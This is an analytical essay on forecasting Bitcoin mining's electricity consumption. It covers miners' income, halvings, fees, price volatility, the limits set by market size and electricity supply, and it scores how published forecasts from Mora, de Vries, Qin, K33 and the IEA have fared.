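Mining efficiency and energy consumption have risen together for most of Bitcoin's history. In the year to June 2024, the mining fleet's energy use per terahash fell by 24%, but its total consumption rose by 17%, according to Fox Business' *US solidifying itself as bitcoin mining hub*.

EPRI reports that mining hardware improved about 17-fold between October 2014 and January 2025, from 500 to 30 J/TH, while yearly consumption rose from around 10 TWh to 175 TWh. The 10 TWh figure is probably much too high, because EPRI's own hashrate and efficiency for October 2014 give 1.2 TWh a year. At EPRI's price of $60 per MWh, 10 TWh would also have cost $600 million, more than the roughly $490 million a year that miners were earning at that month's coin price. Calculating from hashrate and efficiency for January 2025 gives 197 TWh, so consumption rose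 about 160-fold.

The revenue equation accounts for this rise without using J/TH. The coin's price rose 284-fold and the subsidy fell to an eighth, so income in dollars rose about 35-fold. The rest of the increase, a factor of four to five, came from the electricity share, which rose from about 15% to between 60 and 70%. This fits the model of machine lives, since hardware improved much more slowly in 2025 than in 2014. The match is partly automatic because the share is calculated from consumption and income. Still, the higher coin price explains most of the growth.

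EPRI calls the pattern an example of Jevons paradox, after the nineteenth-century economist who argued that more efficient steam engines would increase the use of coal. The paradox is the extreme case of what energy economists call the rebound effect. When a car uses less fuel per kilometre, driving becomes cheaper and people drive more, which cancels part of the saving:

rebound = 1 − (actual saving ÷ saving if use had not changed)

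If a new car needs half as much fuel per kilometre but its owner drives 20% further, fuel use falls by 40% instead of 50%. The extra driving cancels a fifth of the expected saving, so the rebound is 20%. At a rebound of 100% the saving disappears, and above 100% greater efficiency raises total consumption, which is called the Jevons paradox.

Mining has a much larger rebound than driving. A driver eventually has driven as far as they want, but miners compete for a fixed number of coins, so each one gains by making more guesses than the others. With a constant electricity share, the rebound is 100%. In the case where J/TH halves but machines cost the same per TH/s, consumption falls by 9% instead of 50%, so the rebound is about 83%.

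The Jevons paradox requires a rebound above 100%, and the record since 2014 doesn't show one. Consumption rose mainly because miners' income did, and better machines are not known to have raised the coin's price. If hardware had stayed at 500 J/TH, the network would have had a far lower hashrate but might have used about as much electricity.

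## Adding up consumption over decades of changing prices and rewards

If miners' income sets their electricity use over several years, forecasting use in 2040, or total use through 2100, mostly means forecasting how many dollars miners will earn. For now, nearly all of that income comes from new coins. The halving schedule fixes how many new coins miners receive, so the uncertainty lies in the coin's price and, after a few more halvings, in the fees.

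### The price growth that keeps consumption steady

With no fees, miners' dollar income holds steady only if the price doubles in the four years between halvings:

(1 + g)⁴ = 2, so g = 2^(1/4) − 1 ≈ 18.9% a year

If the price of electricity and the share of income miners spend on it stay the same, consumption rises when the coin's price more than doubles from one halving to the next and falls when it grows more slowly. A price of $60,000 in late 2026 would have to reach $1.92 million by 2046 to offset the five halvings in between.

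The past record shows how demanding that is. In *Addressing the Diminishing Block Subsidy* (2026), an online discussion among Bitcoin developers, Anthony Towns posted the dollar value of each block's subsidy month by month since 2010. Each four-year interval in the table below contains one halving, so the last column shows how far price growth offset the halving.

| Start of April | Subsidy per block ($) | Ratio to four years earlier |
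|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 11,968 | |
| 2018 | 85,209 | 7.1 |
| 2022 | 289,260 | 3.4 |
| 2026 | 212,731 | 0.74 |

Towns posted the data to show that the subsidy still seemed to be increasing in dollars. Its dollar value did rise between 2014 and 2022, but over the latest four years the price grew only about 10% a year and the subsidy lost a quarter of its value. The result depends heavily on the end dates, since the subsidy's value rose by about 76% from the slump of December 2022 to late November 2026.

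Some Bitcoin supporters argue that each halving by itself doubles the price. In Bitcoin Magazine's *Projecting Bitcoin's Future Energy Use* (2021), the engineer Hass McCook reasons that savers put a steady number of dollars a day into Bitcoin, so when half as many new coins are issued, each must sell for twice as much. Assuming no growth in demand, McCook expected a price of $60,000 in 2026 and $120,000 in 2031. The price on 27 November 2026 was $59,864, very close to the forecast, but it had been $126,000 thirteen months earlier, and the hashprice Belov reports for 6 December implies about $44,000.

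*Elementary Bitcoin economics* (2022) gives a reason to doubt that halvings push up the price. Miners had already produced more than 90% of all coins that will ever exist, so the remaining ones should matter less and less to the price. The next halving will cut yearly issuance from about 0.8% of existing coins to 0.4%, and ordinary selling by existing holders can easily outweigh a change of that size. A forecaster should treat the 18.9% annual price growth needed to offset halvings as a threshold that the price may or may not reach.

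### Summing the periods

Take E as the average yearly consumption in the first four-year period. In the next period the subsidy halves and the price is (1 + g)⁴ times higher, so consumption changes by the factor

r = (1 + g)⁴ ÷ 2

and by the same factor again in every later period. The total is 4E + 4Er + 4Er² and so on. When r is below 1, this adds up to:

total = 4E ÷ (1 − r)

The first two periods contribute 4E(1 + r), which is a share of 1 − r² of the total.

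For example, suppose the first period starts at the April 2028 halving with the coin at $60,000. Miners then earn about $4.9 billion a year from 82,125 new coins. If they spend 65% of that income on electricity at $50 per MWh, E is 64 TWh.

| Yearly price growth | r | Total, as a multiple of E | Total if E is 64 TWh | Share in the first eight years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.50 | 8.0 | 510 TWh | 75% |
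| 5% | 0.61 | 10.2 | 650 TWh | 63% |
| 10% | 0.73 | 14.9 | 960 TWh | 46% |
| 15% | 0.87 | 31.9 | 2,040 TWh | 24% |
| 18% | 0.97 | 131 | 8,400 TWh | 6% |
| 18.9% or more | 1 or more | no limit | no limit | |

If the coin price stays flat, miners will use most of their post-2028 electricity before 2036, so a near-term forecast covers most of the long-term total. The sixteen months before the 2028 halving would add 180 to 270 TWh, depending on how fast miners adjust to the recent fall in price. If the price grows 15% a year, three-quarters of the total comes after 2036, when the price is very uncertain. Raising the growth rate to 18% quadruples the total, and no method of forecasting coin prices can distinguish between those two rates.

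The formula simplifies in several ways. Some of them hardly matter:

- The sum runs forever, but the subsidy ends around 2140. At 15% growth only 2% of the total falls after that date. At 18% it is 42%, so the 8,400 TWh figure is a mathematical curiosity.
- Miners' slow adjustment after a halving moves some consumption between periods but changes the total less.

Other assumptions matter more. The growth rate g is growth relative to the price of electricity, so if electricity prices rise 2% a year, the hurdle rises from 18.9% to 21.3%. If electricity's share of income rises permanently from 65% to 80%, the whole total rises by 23%. The formula also assumes constant growth, but the table of subsidy values shows that growth has never been constant.

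Consumption may also respond more than proportionally to income. *An Examination of Bitcoin's Structural Shortcomings as Money* (2025) reports an estimate by Ciaian and colleagues that between 2014 and 2021 a lasting 1% change in mining rewards changed the network's security, which depends on its hashrate, by 1.38 to 1.85%. At that rate, a halving would cut hashrate by 62 to 72% if the price stayed flat. However, income rose in those years while mining machines improved quickly, so some of the extra response probably reflects better hardware. Electricity use should follow income more closely than hashrate does.

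### Other ways to pay miners

Bitcoin's designer chose its halving schedule, which has a large effect on the network's total energy use over the long run. Other coins pay their miners differently.

Monero, a cryptocurrency designed for private payments, reduced its reward gradually until May 2022 and has since paid miners a fixed 0.6 XMR, its own coin, per block. Moneropedia's *Tail Emission* explains that without a permanent reward, competition would drive fees down and miners would stop mining. With a fixed reward, which Dogecoin also has, r is (1 + g)⁴. Consumption therefore stays constant if the price is flat and rises if the price keeps growing, and in both cases the running total never levels off.

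Todd, in *surprisingly tail emission is not inflationary*, shows that a fixed reward doesn't make the number of coins grow forever, because owners keep losing them through deaths, accidents and forgotten passwords. If miners add k coins a year and owners lose a fraction λ of the supply each year, the supply settles at k ÷ λ, where losses equal new coins. Miners then earn a fraction λ of the currency's total value each year. Todd guesses that λ is 1% or less. At 1%, Bitcoin's late-November value of $1.2 trillion would give miners $12 billion a year, more than they earn now. So a mature coin with a fixed reward could use electricity in proportion to its value indefinitely.

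Bitcoin's developers have discussed a much smaller permanent reward. The opening post of *Addressing the Diminishing Block Subsidy* proposes 0.25 BTC per block from 2040, or 13,140 BTC a year. At $60,000 a coin, that would support about 10 TWh a year. Pieter Wuille, a long-standing Bitcoin developer, called the idea "a complete non-starter" because people chose Bitcoin for its limit of 21 million coins. Todd adds that every user would have to update their software, because existing copies would reject the new rule, and that Bitcoin's users, unlike Monero's, are not used to such changes. A long-run forecast can give the permanent reward a small probability and set a minimum for consumption in the scenarios where it happens.

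If Bitcoin's rules don't change, fees alone will eventually pay its miners. Consumption will then depend on whether users keep paying the same number of coins, the same number of dollars, or the same fraction of Bitcoin's total value. Fees that stay constant in coins act like a fixed reward in coins. If fees stay constant in dollars, the coin's price will stop affecting consumption once the subsidy is negligible.

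### Will fees replace the subsidy?

Bitcoin's designer, Satoshi Nakamoto, predicted in the BitcoinTalk post *Re: What's with this odd generation?* that fees would become miners' main pay in a few decades, and that in 20 years there would "either be very large transaction volume or no volume".

The table shows fees at several dates. The last column gives how much electricity fees at that level would buy without the subsidy, assuming $60,000 a coin, a 65% electricity share and $50 per MWh. The 2017 and 2021 figures come from Gonzalez-Barahona, and the 2020 figure comes from Lasi and Saul's *A System Dynamics Model of Bitcoin* (2020). The June 2025 figure comes from The Energy Mag's *Bitcoin Transaction Fees Drop Below 1% of Block Rewards* (2025), and the November 2026 figure comes from BTC Mining Markets.

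| Date | Fees per block (BTC) | Fees per block ($, at the time) | Consumption from fees alone (TWh a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2017 | 3.5 | 38,000 or more | 142 |
| Spring 2020 | 0.21 | 1,500 | 8.5 |
| June 2021 | 0.69 | 25,600 | 28 |
| June 2025 | 0.030 | 3,200 | 1.2 |
| November 2026 | 0.019 | 1,150 | 0.8 |

At today's fees, a Bitcoin network without a subsidy would use less than 1 TWh a year, about half a per cent of what it uses now. Fees would have to rise about 165-fold to replace the current subsidy.

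Peaks in fees partly support Nakamoto's prediction. *Bitcoin under Volatile Block Rewards* (2024) reports that fees equalled or exceeded the subsidy at times in December 2023 and on 20 April 2024, the day after the last halving, so users will pay that much when block space is scarce enough. Towns also expects miners to work harder at collecting fees once the subsidy's dollar value starts to fall.

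Gregory Maxwell, another developer in the 2026 discussion, questions whether fees need to match the subsidy. He points out that Bitcoin's fees alone exceed the total mining income of some smaller coins that seem to work. Towns put the income of one of these, Bitcoin Cash, at about $745 per block. Maxwell makes a good argument about security, but it gives no reason to expect high consumption, because a network that runs safely on $1,150 a block would use very little electricity.

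Block space could also become scarcer if blocks were allowed to shrink when demand is weak, an idea from the developer Jameson Lopp. The discussion's opening poster estimated that if the fee then settled at 40 satoshis (hundred-millionths of a bitcoin) per byte, about a quarter of current payments would remain. They would fill 418,000 bytes, and miners would collect 0.167 BTC per block. If Bitcoin moved to larger signatures that resist quantum computers, the figure might be 0.20 to 0.24 BTC. The shares of payments assumed to remain are guesses, ranging from 5% for trades in tokens called Runes to 100% for the largest payments. At $60,000 per bitcoin, 0.167 BTC per block would support about 7 TWh a year.

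The evidence against fees replacing the subsidy is stronger. Todd found that fees had not stayed above 5 to 10% of miners' income in any proof-of-work currency except Ethereum, where they did for about a year from June 2020. According to the blog post *fee only bitcoin* (2024), the average payment in May 2024 carried a fee of $3.21, while miners received $65.72 for it. New coins therefore covered 95% of the cost, and they now cover more than 99%.

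Users can also pay through systems that settle many payments in one entry on the main ledger. Gonzalez-Barahona notes that these systems lower both fees and the maximum energy use. *An Examination of Bitcoin's Structural Shortcomings as Money* argues that fees high enough to replace the subsidy would limit the ledger to large, infrequent payments between institutions and rich people.

A contributor to the 2026 discussion also points out that the people who pay fees are not the ones who most want security. A sender wants a payment to go through and stops caring about the network soon afterwards. Long-term holders want the network to stay secure for decades, but once the subsidy ends they pay nothing unless they move their coins.

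The opening post also argues that users think about fees in dollars, so fees in coins fall as the price rises. The table supports this, at least for quiet periods. The coin's price rose about eightfold between spring 2020 and November 2026, but the dollar fee per block fell from $1,500 to $1,150. Projections that held fees constant in coins, or as a share of Bitcoin's value, would have been about ten times too high by the end of that period.

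Fees also determine the level at which consumption stops falling. Sedlmeir and colleagues calculated that if prices and fees stayed as they were in early 2020, consumption would fall by 40% after four years, 60% after eight and 70% after twelve. It would settle at about 20 TWh, because fees made up about a fifth of miners' income in early 2020. With the fees of November 2026, the same calculation gives a minimum of 0.6% of the starting level.

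Miners paid only in fees might also switch off for a while after each block. Kılıç and Akar (2026), in *Capital Costs Protect the Network*, model this "mining gap". Each new block clears out the best-paying payments, so the next block is worth little until new fees build up. Using Bitcoin data from 2026, they find that the gap first appears in 2044 or 2056, depending on the scenario, and by 2070 lasts about two and a half minutes in every ten. If fees fall in bitcoin terms, no gap appears before 2070.

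In the earlier example of $10 billion in income, idling machines a quarter of the time would raise equipment and other costs from $33 to $44 per MWh and cut consumption by about 12%. This reduction is small compared with the uncertainty about fees.

The risk to security could matter more, because it could affect the coin's price. *Bitcoin After Block Rewards* (Lee, 2026) compares what a miner earns by following the rules with what it could earn by breaking them, for example by holding back a block. The extra gain needed to make cheating worthwhile is proportional to the income from an ordinary block, so it shrinks along with the reward. Lee found no lasting rise in signs of cheating around the 2024 halving, but in the model without a subsidy, even a small private gain makes cheating worthwhile. If users came to distrust the network, miners' income would fall for a reason that halving formulas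 don't include.

### Two long projections

Qin and colleagues made the best-known projection to 2100. They use the revenue equation with their 60% electricity share and power at $50 per MWh. Income has two parts:

income = V × (new coins ÷ existing coins) + V × β

V is the total value of all bitcoins, and β is yearly fees as a fraction of it. V is assumed to grow by 6% a year, the average growth in the value of the world's gold from 1994 to 2019. The estimate of β, 0.18%, also comes from gold. It is the product of gold's yearly trading volume relative to its total value (3.37), the share of trading outside exchanges (0.58) and a typical bank's fee (0.09%).

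Consumption starts at 60 TWh in 2020 and falls as the subsidy shrinks, because Bitcoin's value grows only 6% a year, far below the 18.9% needed to offset the halvings. By their equation, consumption reaches its low of roughly 18 TWh soon after 2040. Fees then become the main reward for miners and grow with Bitcoin's value, which raises consumption to about 400 TWh in 2100 and 4,000 TWh in 2140.

The early part of the projection is already far too low. Their equation gives about 32 TWh for 2026, while the fleet-based estimate for late November is around 200 TWh. The main reason is that Bitcoin's total value is about four times what they assumed. They anticipated this possibility in an alternative case that kept Bitcoin at its December 2020 share of gold's value, 4.4% instead of 1.9%. That case gave 100 TWh for 2021, compared with Cambridge's revised estimate of 89 TWh.

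The assumed fee ratio, β, matters more for 2100. It fitted 2020 well, putting fees at 6.8% of miners' income when the observed share was 6.4%. In November 2026, however, fees were running at about 0.005% of Bitcoin's value a year, one thirty-sixth of β. Starting from today's value and keeping 6% growth, the paper's equation gives about 1,900 TWh in 2100 with the original β and 54 TWh with the current ratio. The paper's sensitivity tests did not vary the fee ratio, although fees provide nearly all of miners' income after the middle of the century.

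K33's *How much energy will Bitcoin consume in the future?* (2022), from a cryptocurrency research firm, stops at 2040. It uses the same kind of equation, with electricity at $50 per MWh and its share of income rising from about 50% to 71%. Fees stay at 0.4 BTC per block, the historical average at the time, so they make up 67% of the reward in 2040. The result depends on the price:

| Coin price in 2040 | K33's forecast (TWh) | With fees at the November 2026 level (TWh) |
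|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 45 | 16 |
| $500,000 | 223 | 80 |
| $2 million | 894 | 322 |

The last column changes only the fees, from 0.4 to 0.019 BTC per block, and every forecast drops by 64%. K33 did warn that at $2 million a coin, each 0.1 BTC of fees per block adds about 150 TWh.

K33's price paths rise in straight lines from about $25,000 in 2022. By the end of 2026, the lowest reaches around $43,000 and the middle one around $140,000. The actual price in late November and early December 2026 was nearest the lowest path, but in October 2025 it was above the middle one, so its position in one year is a poor guide to 2040. With actual prices and fees for late November, K33's equation gives about 107 TWh. This is roughly half the fleet-based estimate because miners were spending nearly all their income on electricity, whereas K33 assumed 54% for 2026.

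### Why the average is higher than the typical outcome

K33 gives no probabilities for its scenarios. If they were equally likely, average consumption in 2040 would be 387 TWh, 74% more than in the middle scenario. Any forecast based on a volatile price has this gap between the average and the middle scenario, and it widens with time.

Suppose a coin's price either doubles or halves each year with equal probability. After two years, it has a 25% chance of being four times its starting value, a 50% chance of being unchanged, and a 25% chance of being a quarter of its starting value. The median, or middle outcome, is still the starting price. But the average of 4, 1, 1 and ¼ is about 1.56 times the starting price, because the price can rise by more than it can fall.

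The usual model of prices is a smoother version of this. The logarithm of the price follows a random walk with drift, as technology costs do in Farmer and Lafond's model. If σ is the yearly volatility and t is the number of years, then:

average price ÷ median price = exp(σ²t ÷ 2)

| Yearly volatility | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.6 | 2.5 |
| 50% | 3.5 | 12 |
| 70% | 12 | 134 |

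Consumption is proportional to the price when the other terms are fixed, so the same ratios apply to it. Two forecasters with the same assumptions could publish figures for 2046 that differ twelvefold if one reports the median and the other the average.

The difference also changes the break-even rule. At 50% volatility, the average price grows about 13% a year faster than the median, so average consumption holds steady if the median price grows by only 4.9% a year. At that growth rate, median consumption falls by 39% every four years, reaching 8% of its starting level after 20 years. Consumption is above today's level after 20 years in about 13% of possible futures, and those futures account for 87% of the average.

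The median better describes what will probably happen, but the average is the right figure for adding up expected costs or emissions because it accounts for the small chance of very high consumption. The average cumulative total is the sum of the yearly averages, but medians don't add up this way. A forecaster who wants the median total should simulate many price paths, add up consumption along each one, and take the middle total. Simulated averages also need care because a few extreme paths can change them a great deal.

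### Limits from market size and electricity supply

Some of those extreme paths reach prices that the world could not pay. In the example with 4.9% median growth, one path in twenty puts the price of a coin above $6.2 million after 20 years. At that price, all bitcoins together would be worth about $130 trillion. All the world's gold was worth about $10 trillion in 2020, based on figures in Qin and colleagues.

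A forecaster can deal with this by capping the price. Suppose it can't exceed $1.5 million, which would make Bitcoin worth about $31 trillion, three times the value of gold in 2020. The median doesn't change, because the cap only affects the top 16% of cases, but the cap lowers average consumption after 20 years from 100% of its starting level to 23%. The choice of cap therefore matters more than most other assumptions in the model, and it is a judgement about how much wealth people will ever hold in Bitcoin, which nobody can estimate from mining data. It is better to show results for two or three caps than to use one without disclosing it.

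A cap also rules out permanent growth at 18.9% a year. At that rate, a price of $60,000 would reach $1.5 million in under 19 years. Once the price stops growing, r drops to 0.5, and the total for all later periods is eight times one year's consumption, plus whatever fees add.

Electricity supply sets a second limit, which can look remote when a forecast is given as a share of all energy. K33 puts its highest forecast, 894 TWh, at 0.36% of the world's energy consumption in 2040, a total that includes oil for cars and gas for heating. The same forecast is about 3.5% of the world's electricity at the level implied by Cambridge's 2024 figures. The 4,000 TWh that Qin and colleagues forecast for 2140 would be roughly a fifth of the world's electricity when they wrote.

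Miners would push up the price of power long before that. If their demand raised it from $50 to $100 per MWh, and their other costs stayed at $33 per MWh, the same income would buy 38% less electricity. Large projections that assume a price of $50 throughout are therefore too high.

A shortage of machines can also keep energy use below the level that mining revenue would support. McCook's most optimistic scenario puts the coin at $6.92 million in 2031, at which the revenue equation would give about 7,400 TWh a year, or 29% of the world's electricity. McCook thought chip factories could not supply nearly enough machines to use that much, and assumed 4,900 EH/s at 7.5 J/TH, which works out to 322 TWh. Manufacturers would charge more for each machine and so collect most of the money that miners would otherwise have spent on electricity.

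## How published forecasts have fared

Published forecasts of Bitcoin's electricity use have missed by as little as a tenth and by as much as a factor of 200. The consumption figures used to score them are themselves estimates. In *Bitcoin energy use* (2019), the International Energy Agency put consumption in 2018 at about 45 TWh. It started from the 31 TWh that a fleet made up entirely of Antminer S9s would have used, then added 42% for cooling and other equipment. The Cambridge index gives 89.0 TWh for 2021 and 95.5 TWh for 2022.

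The energy-use estimates used to score forecasts are also uncertain. A forecast error of 10 to 15% is within that uncertainty, so it is weak evidence of the forecaster's skill. A forecast's score can also change later, because Cambridge sometimes revises its past estimates.

### Bitcoin and two degrees of warming

The most famous projection is also the least accurate. In October 2018, Camilo Mora and colleagues at the University of Hawaiʻi concluded in a *Nature Climate Change* commentary that Bitcoin's emissions alone could push global warming above 2°C in less than three decades. The press release from the University of Hawaiʻi at Mānoa, *Bitcoin can push global warming above 2°C in a couple decades* (2018), gave a date as early as 2033.

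Masanet, Shehabi and colleagues (2019), in *Implausible projections overestimate near-term Bitcoin CO2 emissions*, reran the calculation, using the original code for 2017 and reconstructing the later steps from the text and graphs. It works like this:

1. For each of the 55,864 blocks mined in 2017, Mora and colleagues picked one of 62 machine models at random and multiplied its energy per guess by the number of guesses the block needed.
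2. They converted the electricity to emissions using the power mix of the countries where the winning pool operated. This gave 69 million tonnes of CO₂ equivalent for the year.
3. They took the emissions per payment, about 665 kg, and held them constant for the next hundred years.
4. They multiplied by a growing number of payments. Bitcoin's share of the world's 314.2 billion yearly cashless payments rose along the path that 40 other technologies, such as dishwashers and credit cards, had followed in the United States.

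The total passed the 2°C threshold in 2028, 2033 or 2039, depending on whether adoption was fast, typical or slow.

Mora and colleagues did not report an electricity figure, but a rerun of their calculation gave 114 TWh for 2017, or about 1,100 kWh per payment. At that rate, the 11 billion payments they assumed for 2020 in their typical case would have used about 12,000 TWh, nearly half of the world's electricity. The network used about 60 TWh that year, so the forecast was about 200 times too high. The 2017 estimate was too high by a factor of four, and the growth after 2017 was overestimated by a factor of about 50.

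#### The estimate for 2017

The list of 62 machines included models from early 2013 that were obsolete by 2017. The efficiencies that Masanet and colleagues list for all 62 average about 2,150 J/TH, roughly 22 times the S9's figure. The 13 least efficient models, each above 5,000 J/TH, make up more than two-thirds of that average and so account for most of the 114 TWh.

Masanet and colleagues then excluded the machines that would have lost money. At a running cost of one cent per kWh, lower than any electricity price on record for miners, the estimate fell to 62 TWh, and at five cents to 28 TWh. With a newer power mix as well, estimated emissions were 15.7 million tonnes instead of 69 million.

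Houy (2019) reached almost the same figure by checking profits block by block. Only 12 of the 62 machine models were profitable all year. If miners had used all 62, they would have spent $6.4 billion on electricity to earn $3.4 billion. Without the unprofitable machines, Houy's estimate is 15.5 million tonnes, with a range of 2.9 to 35.1 million depending on which profitable machines miners used.

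Even 28 TWh may be too high, because the estimate still weights every profitable hardware model equally, an assumption that Cambridge dropped in 2023. If every miner had used an S9, computing the year's hashes would have taken only about 5 TWh.

#### The growth after 2017

Basing the forecast on the number of payments caused a far larger error, since a fuller block takes no more guesses to mine than an emptier one. Masanet and colleagues applied Mora's method to a case where Bitcoin handled all the world's cashless payments. At the 2017 average of 1,974 payments per block, miners would have to produce 18,170 blocks an hour, compared with the actual rate of about six.

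The year 2018 provided a direct test of the link between Bitcoin payments and electricity consumption. The number of payments fell by 22%, but consumption rose. Judging by the electricity estimates for the two years, the network made five to six times as many guesses as in 2017.

Mora and colleagues also assumed sudden jumps in use. Payments would have had to rise 108-fold in three years in the typical case and 76-fold in six years in the slow one, after growing by 1.3 to 2.3 times a year over the previous five. Some of the steepness came from mistakenly treating the first year in the data as the first year of use for many of the 40 technologies. They dated electric power from 1908, when 10% of American households already had it, although Thomas Edison had begun selling it in Manhattan in 1882. Leaving out the slow early years made every curve too steep at the start.

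Dittmar and Praktiknjo published another critique in the same journal in 2019. According to Paez's *Brandolini's Law in Action* (2024), they argued that the projection would require the world's electricity generation to triple within five years. They also pointed out that limits on the size and timing of blocks cap the number of payments Bitcoin can process. Paez wrote for the Bitcoin Policy Institute, which has an interest in discrediting high estimates, but Masanet and colleagues made similar points independently.

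#### The reply

Mora and colleagues answered that they had offered a scenario, not a forecast. Their original wording supports this, since they wrote that they could not predict Bitcoin's fate and made their conclusion depend on Bitcoin spreading as fast as other widely used technologies.

The reply weakens the complaint that such growth was implausible, since a scenario can examine what would happen if Bitcoin took over the world's payments, even if that is unlikely. The dating mistake is still an error, because the scenario was supposed to follow the history of those 40 technologies and didn't.

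The criticism of the 2017 figure holds in full, because that year had already ended and no assumption about the future affects which machines were profitable in it.

The criticism of using payments to predict emissions also holds. A scenario of the form "if payments grow this much, emissions will grow this much" fails when emissions don't depend on payments, even if every assumption about adoption comes true.

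Masanet and colleagues also objected that Mora's team held hardware efficiency constant for a century. More efficient machines would have changed long-run consumption little, because miners spend roughly what they earn. The more serious omission is that Mora and colleagues did not explain where miners would get the income to pay for the electricity. At five cents per kWh, 1,100 kWh per payment costs $55, so the typical case for 2020 needed about $600 billion of electricity, roughly a hundred times miners' annual income at the early 2020 rate.

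### Forecasts from miners' income

Alex de Vries, who runs the Digiconomist website and its widely quoted energy index, has published several forecasts that start from miners' income. De Vries, in *Bitcoin's Growing Energy Problem* (2018), took the $15.34 million that miners earned on 16 March 2018 and assumed that they would end up spending 60% of such income on electricity at five cents per kWh:

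$15.34 million × 0.60 ÷ $0.05 = 184 million kWh a day, or 7.67 GW

That is 67 TWh a year. He expected the network to move towards this level and wrote that it could get there during 2018. The network used about 45 TWh that year, so the forecast was 49% too high as a figure for the whole year.

The network may have briefly reached the forecast level of power use. The hashrate was about 60 EH/s in late 2018, before the coin lost almost half its value. A fleet of S9s at that hashrate would have drawn 5.9 GW, or 6.5 GW with Cambridge's 10% allowance for overhead and 8.4 GW with the IEA's 42%. The forecast was therefore either slightly too high or about right for a few weeks. It then failed because the price collapsed, with the coin losing 80% of its value between December 2017 and December 2018, according to the IEA.

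Electricity's 60% share of lifetime cost was also high for the short run. De Vries calculated it from the estimated $500 cost of making an S9, because he was describing a state in which even the manufacturer, Bitmain, earned no profit. Electricity was then 55% of the machine's lifetime cost if it lasted one year and 71% if it lasted two. But miners at the time were paying about $1,900 per machine. At that price and a life of 18 months, electricity's share falls to 32%, and the same equation gives 4.1 GW, or 36 TWh a year. Actual use was between that figure and the one De Vries got with the 60% share.

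De Vries checked whether manufacturers could supply enough machines, which few forecasters do. Reports from the chip industry suggested that Bitmain could build 6.5 million S9s in 2018, enough to draw 8.92 GW and add about 91 EH/s, or 7.6 EH/s a month. The hashrate rose by about 5 EH/s a month between mid-March and the autumn peak. Chip orders showed that the forecast was physically possible, but they were a poor guide to how many machines miners would switch on.

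#### The 2021 figures

De Vries estimated the network's energy use again when Bitcoin's price soared. He put it at up to 184 TWh a year at January 2021 prices (Scimex, *Booming Bitcoin could 'lock in' huge energy use equivalent to London's emissions*), then raised the figure to as much as 241 TWh as the price kept rising (Technology Networks, *Bitcoin's Jawdropping Energy Consumption Rivals London's, Could Impact Global Security*).

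Cambridge's estimates for 2021 and 2022 are about half of the 184 TWh figure and well under half of the 241 TWh one. The 184 TWh forecast looks 77% too high against Cambridge's original 2021 estimate of 104.0 TWh, and 107% too high against the revised estimate of 89.0 TWh. A shortage of machines and sites in 2021 kept miners from using as much electricity as their income could pay for, and by the time they could, bitcoin's price had fallen.

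More efficient hardware also offset much of the effect of growing computing power on energy use. Neumueller found that between January 2021 and September 2022 the hashrate rose by 75.8% while estimated consumption fell by 1.1%. He used the index as it stood before the 2023 revision, but the revised annual figures still show consumption rising only 7% from 2021 to 2022.

One part of the 2021 forecast did well. De Vries expected that a fall in the coin's price would probably not reduce energy use soon, because miners had already ordered their machines. The price slumped in 2022, but consumption was higher than in 2021.

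The equation was also accurate under later conditions. With electricity at 60% of miners' income and a price of five cents per kWh, it gives 184 TWh for an income of $15.3 billion a year. Miners were earning almost exactly that at the end of 2024, when the Cambridge index stood at 183 TWh. Nearly four years of hardware deliveries had let consumption catch up with income. The match is partly luck, since electricity's share of income has ranged from 60% to over 100% since then, but it suggests that de Vries's main mistake in 2021 was about timing.

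According to Paez, a 2021 review by Lei and colleagues found that de Vries's index fully met none of ten good practices for estimating Bitcoin's electricity use and completely failed four. Much of the criticism of the index concerns its use to estimate current consumption, the task at which a method that ignores delivery times performs worst.

### China's mining in 2024

In April 2021 Jiang, Li and colleagues published *Policy assessments for the carbon emission flows and sustainability of Bitcoin blockchain operation in China*. They simulated how profits, hashrate and power use affect one another in the Chinese mining industry, and projected that the industry's energy use would peak at about 297 TWh in 2024 if the government did nothing.

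Within weeks, in May 2021, China's cabinet called for a crackdown on mining, and by the end of June provincial authorities had closed most of the large sites. The forecast's condition no longer held, so strictly speaking nobody can score it.

The projection's scale can still be checked against world totals, because China's ban mostly moved mining abroad. On the Cambridge index, worldwide mining used electricity at annualised rates of 137 to 183 TWh in 2024, so the projection for China alone was at least 60% above the world total. If covert miners had kept a fifth of the network in China, they would have used less than 40 TWh.

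Miners' income is another reason to think that the forecast would have been far too high even without the ban. At $50 per MWh, 297 TWh costs about $14.8 billion, nearly as much as miners worldwide were earning a year at the end of 2024. To use that much power, Chinese miners would have needed a much higher coin price, or cheaper power and almost all of the world's rewards.

The IEA put China's share of Bitcoin mining at 60 to 70% in 2019, so a single government could disrupt most of the network. A forecaster in early 2021 could therefore have given some probability to a ban without being able to predict its date. Jiang and colleagues compared several policies, including carbon taxes and rules on where miners could operate, but their headline estimate assumed none of them.

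### The IEA's forecast for 2026

In January 2024, the IEA estimated that cryptocurrencies had used 110 TWh in 2022 and forecast a 40% increase by 2026 (S&P Global, 2024). Data Center Frontier's *IEA Study Sees AI, Cryptocurrency Doubling Data Center Energy Consumption by 2026* gives the 2026 forecast as about 160 TWh, up from 130 TWh in 2023, of which Bitcoin used 120 TWh.

The starting figure was reasonable, since Cambridge's revised index showed Bitcoin using 70.4 TWh in the first seven and a half months of 2023, a pace of about 113 TWh a year.

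The forecast was well below the Cambridge index's peak of 180 TWh in March 2024, but above the 137 TWh the index showed after the halving.

The hashrate has averaged roughly 1,000 EH/s in 2026. If the fleet averages 19 J/TH and overhead adds 10%, Bitcoin alone would use about 183 TWh this year. The forecast therefore looks about 13% too low, which is within the uncertainty in actual consumption. If this year's shutdowns of old machines have lowered the fleet's average to 17 J/TH, consumption would be about 164 TWh and the forecast almost exactly right.

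Against the outdated 138 TWh that van Rooyen quotes, the IEA's forecast would look 16% too high.

The good result is partly due to the fall in the coin's price. In December 2025 the network was using about 209 TWh a year, including overhead, so a forecast of 160 TWh for 2025 would have looked much worse then than the same figure does for 2026. The December 2024 plateau forecast also benefited by chance from the fall in price.

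### Accuracy at longer horizons

All of these forecasts are for dates within about three years. Mora's scenario ran for a century, but only its early years can be scored. Evidence about forecasts ten or more years ahead has to come from other fields.

The closest match to forecasting a network's energy use is forecasting a country's. In *What Can History Teach Us?*, Craig, Gadgil and Koomey (2002) reviewed forecasts of American energy use in 2000 that were made at least two decades earlier. Most were too high, and the forecasters had understated their uncertainty. For example, they did not foresee how much more energy-efficient the economy would become after the oil shocks of the 1970s.

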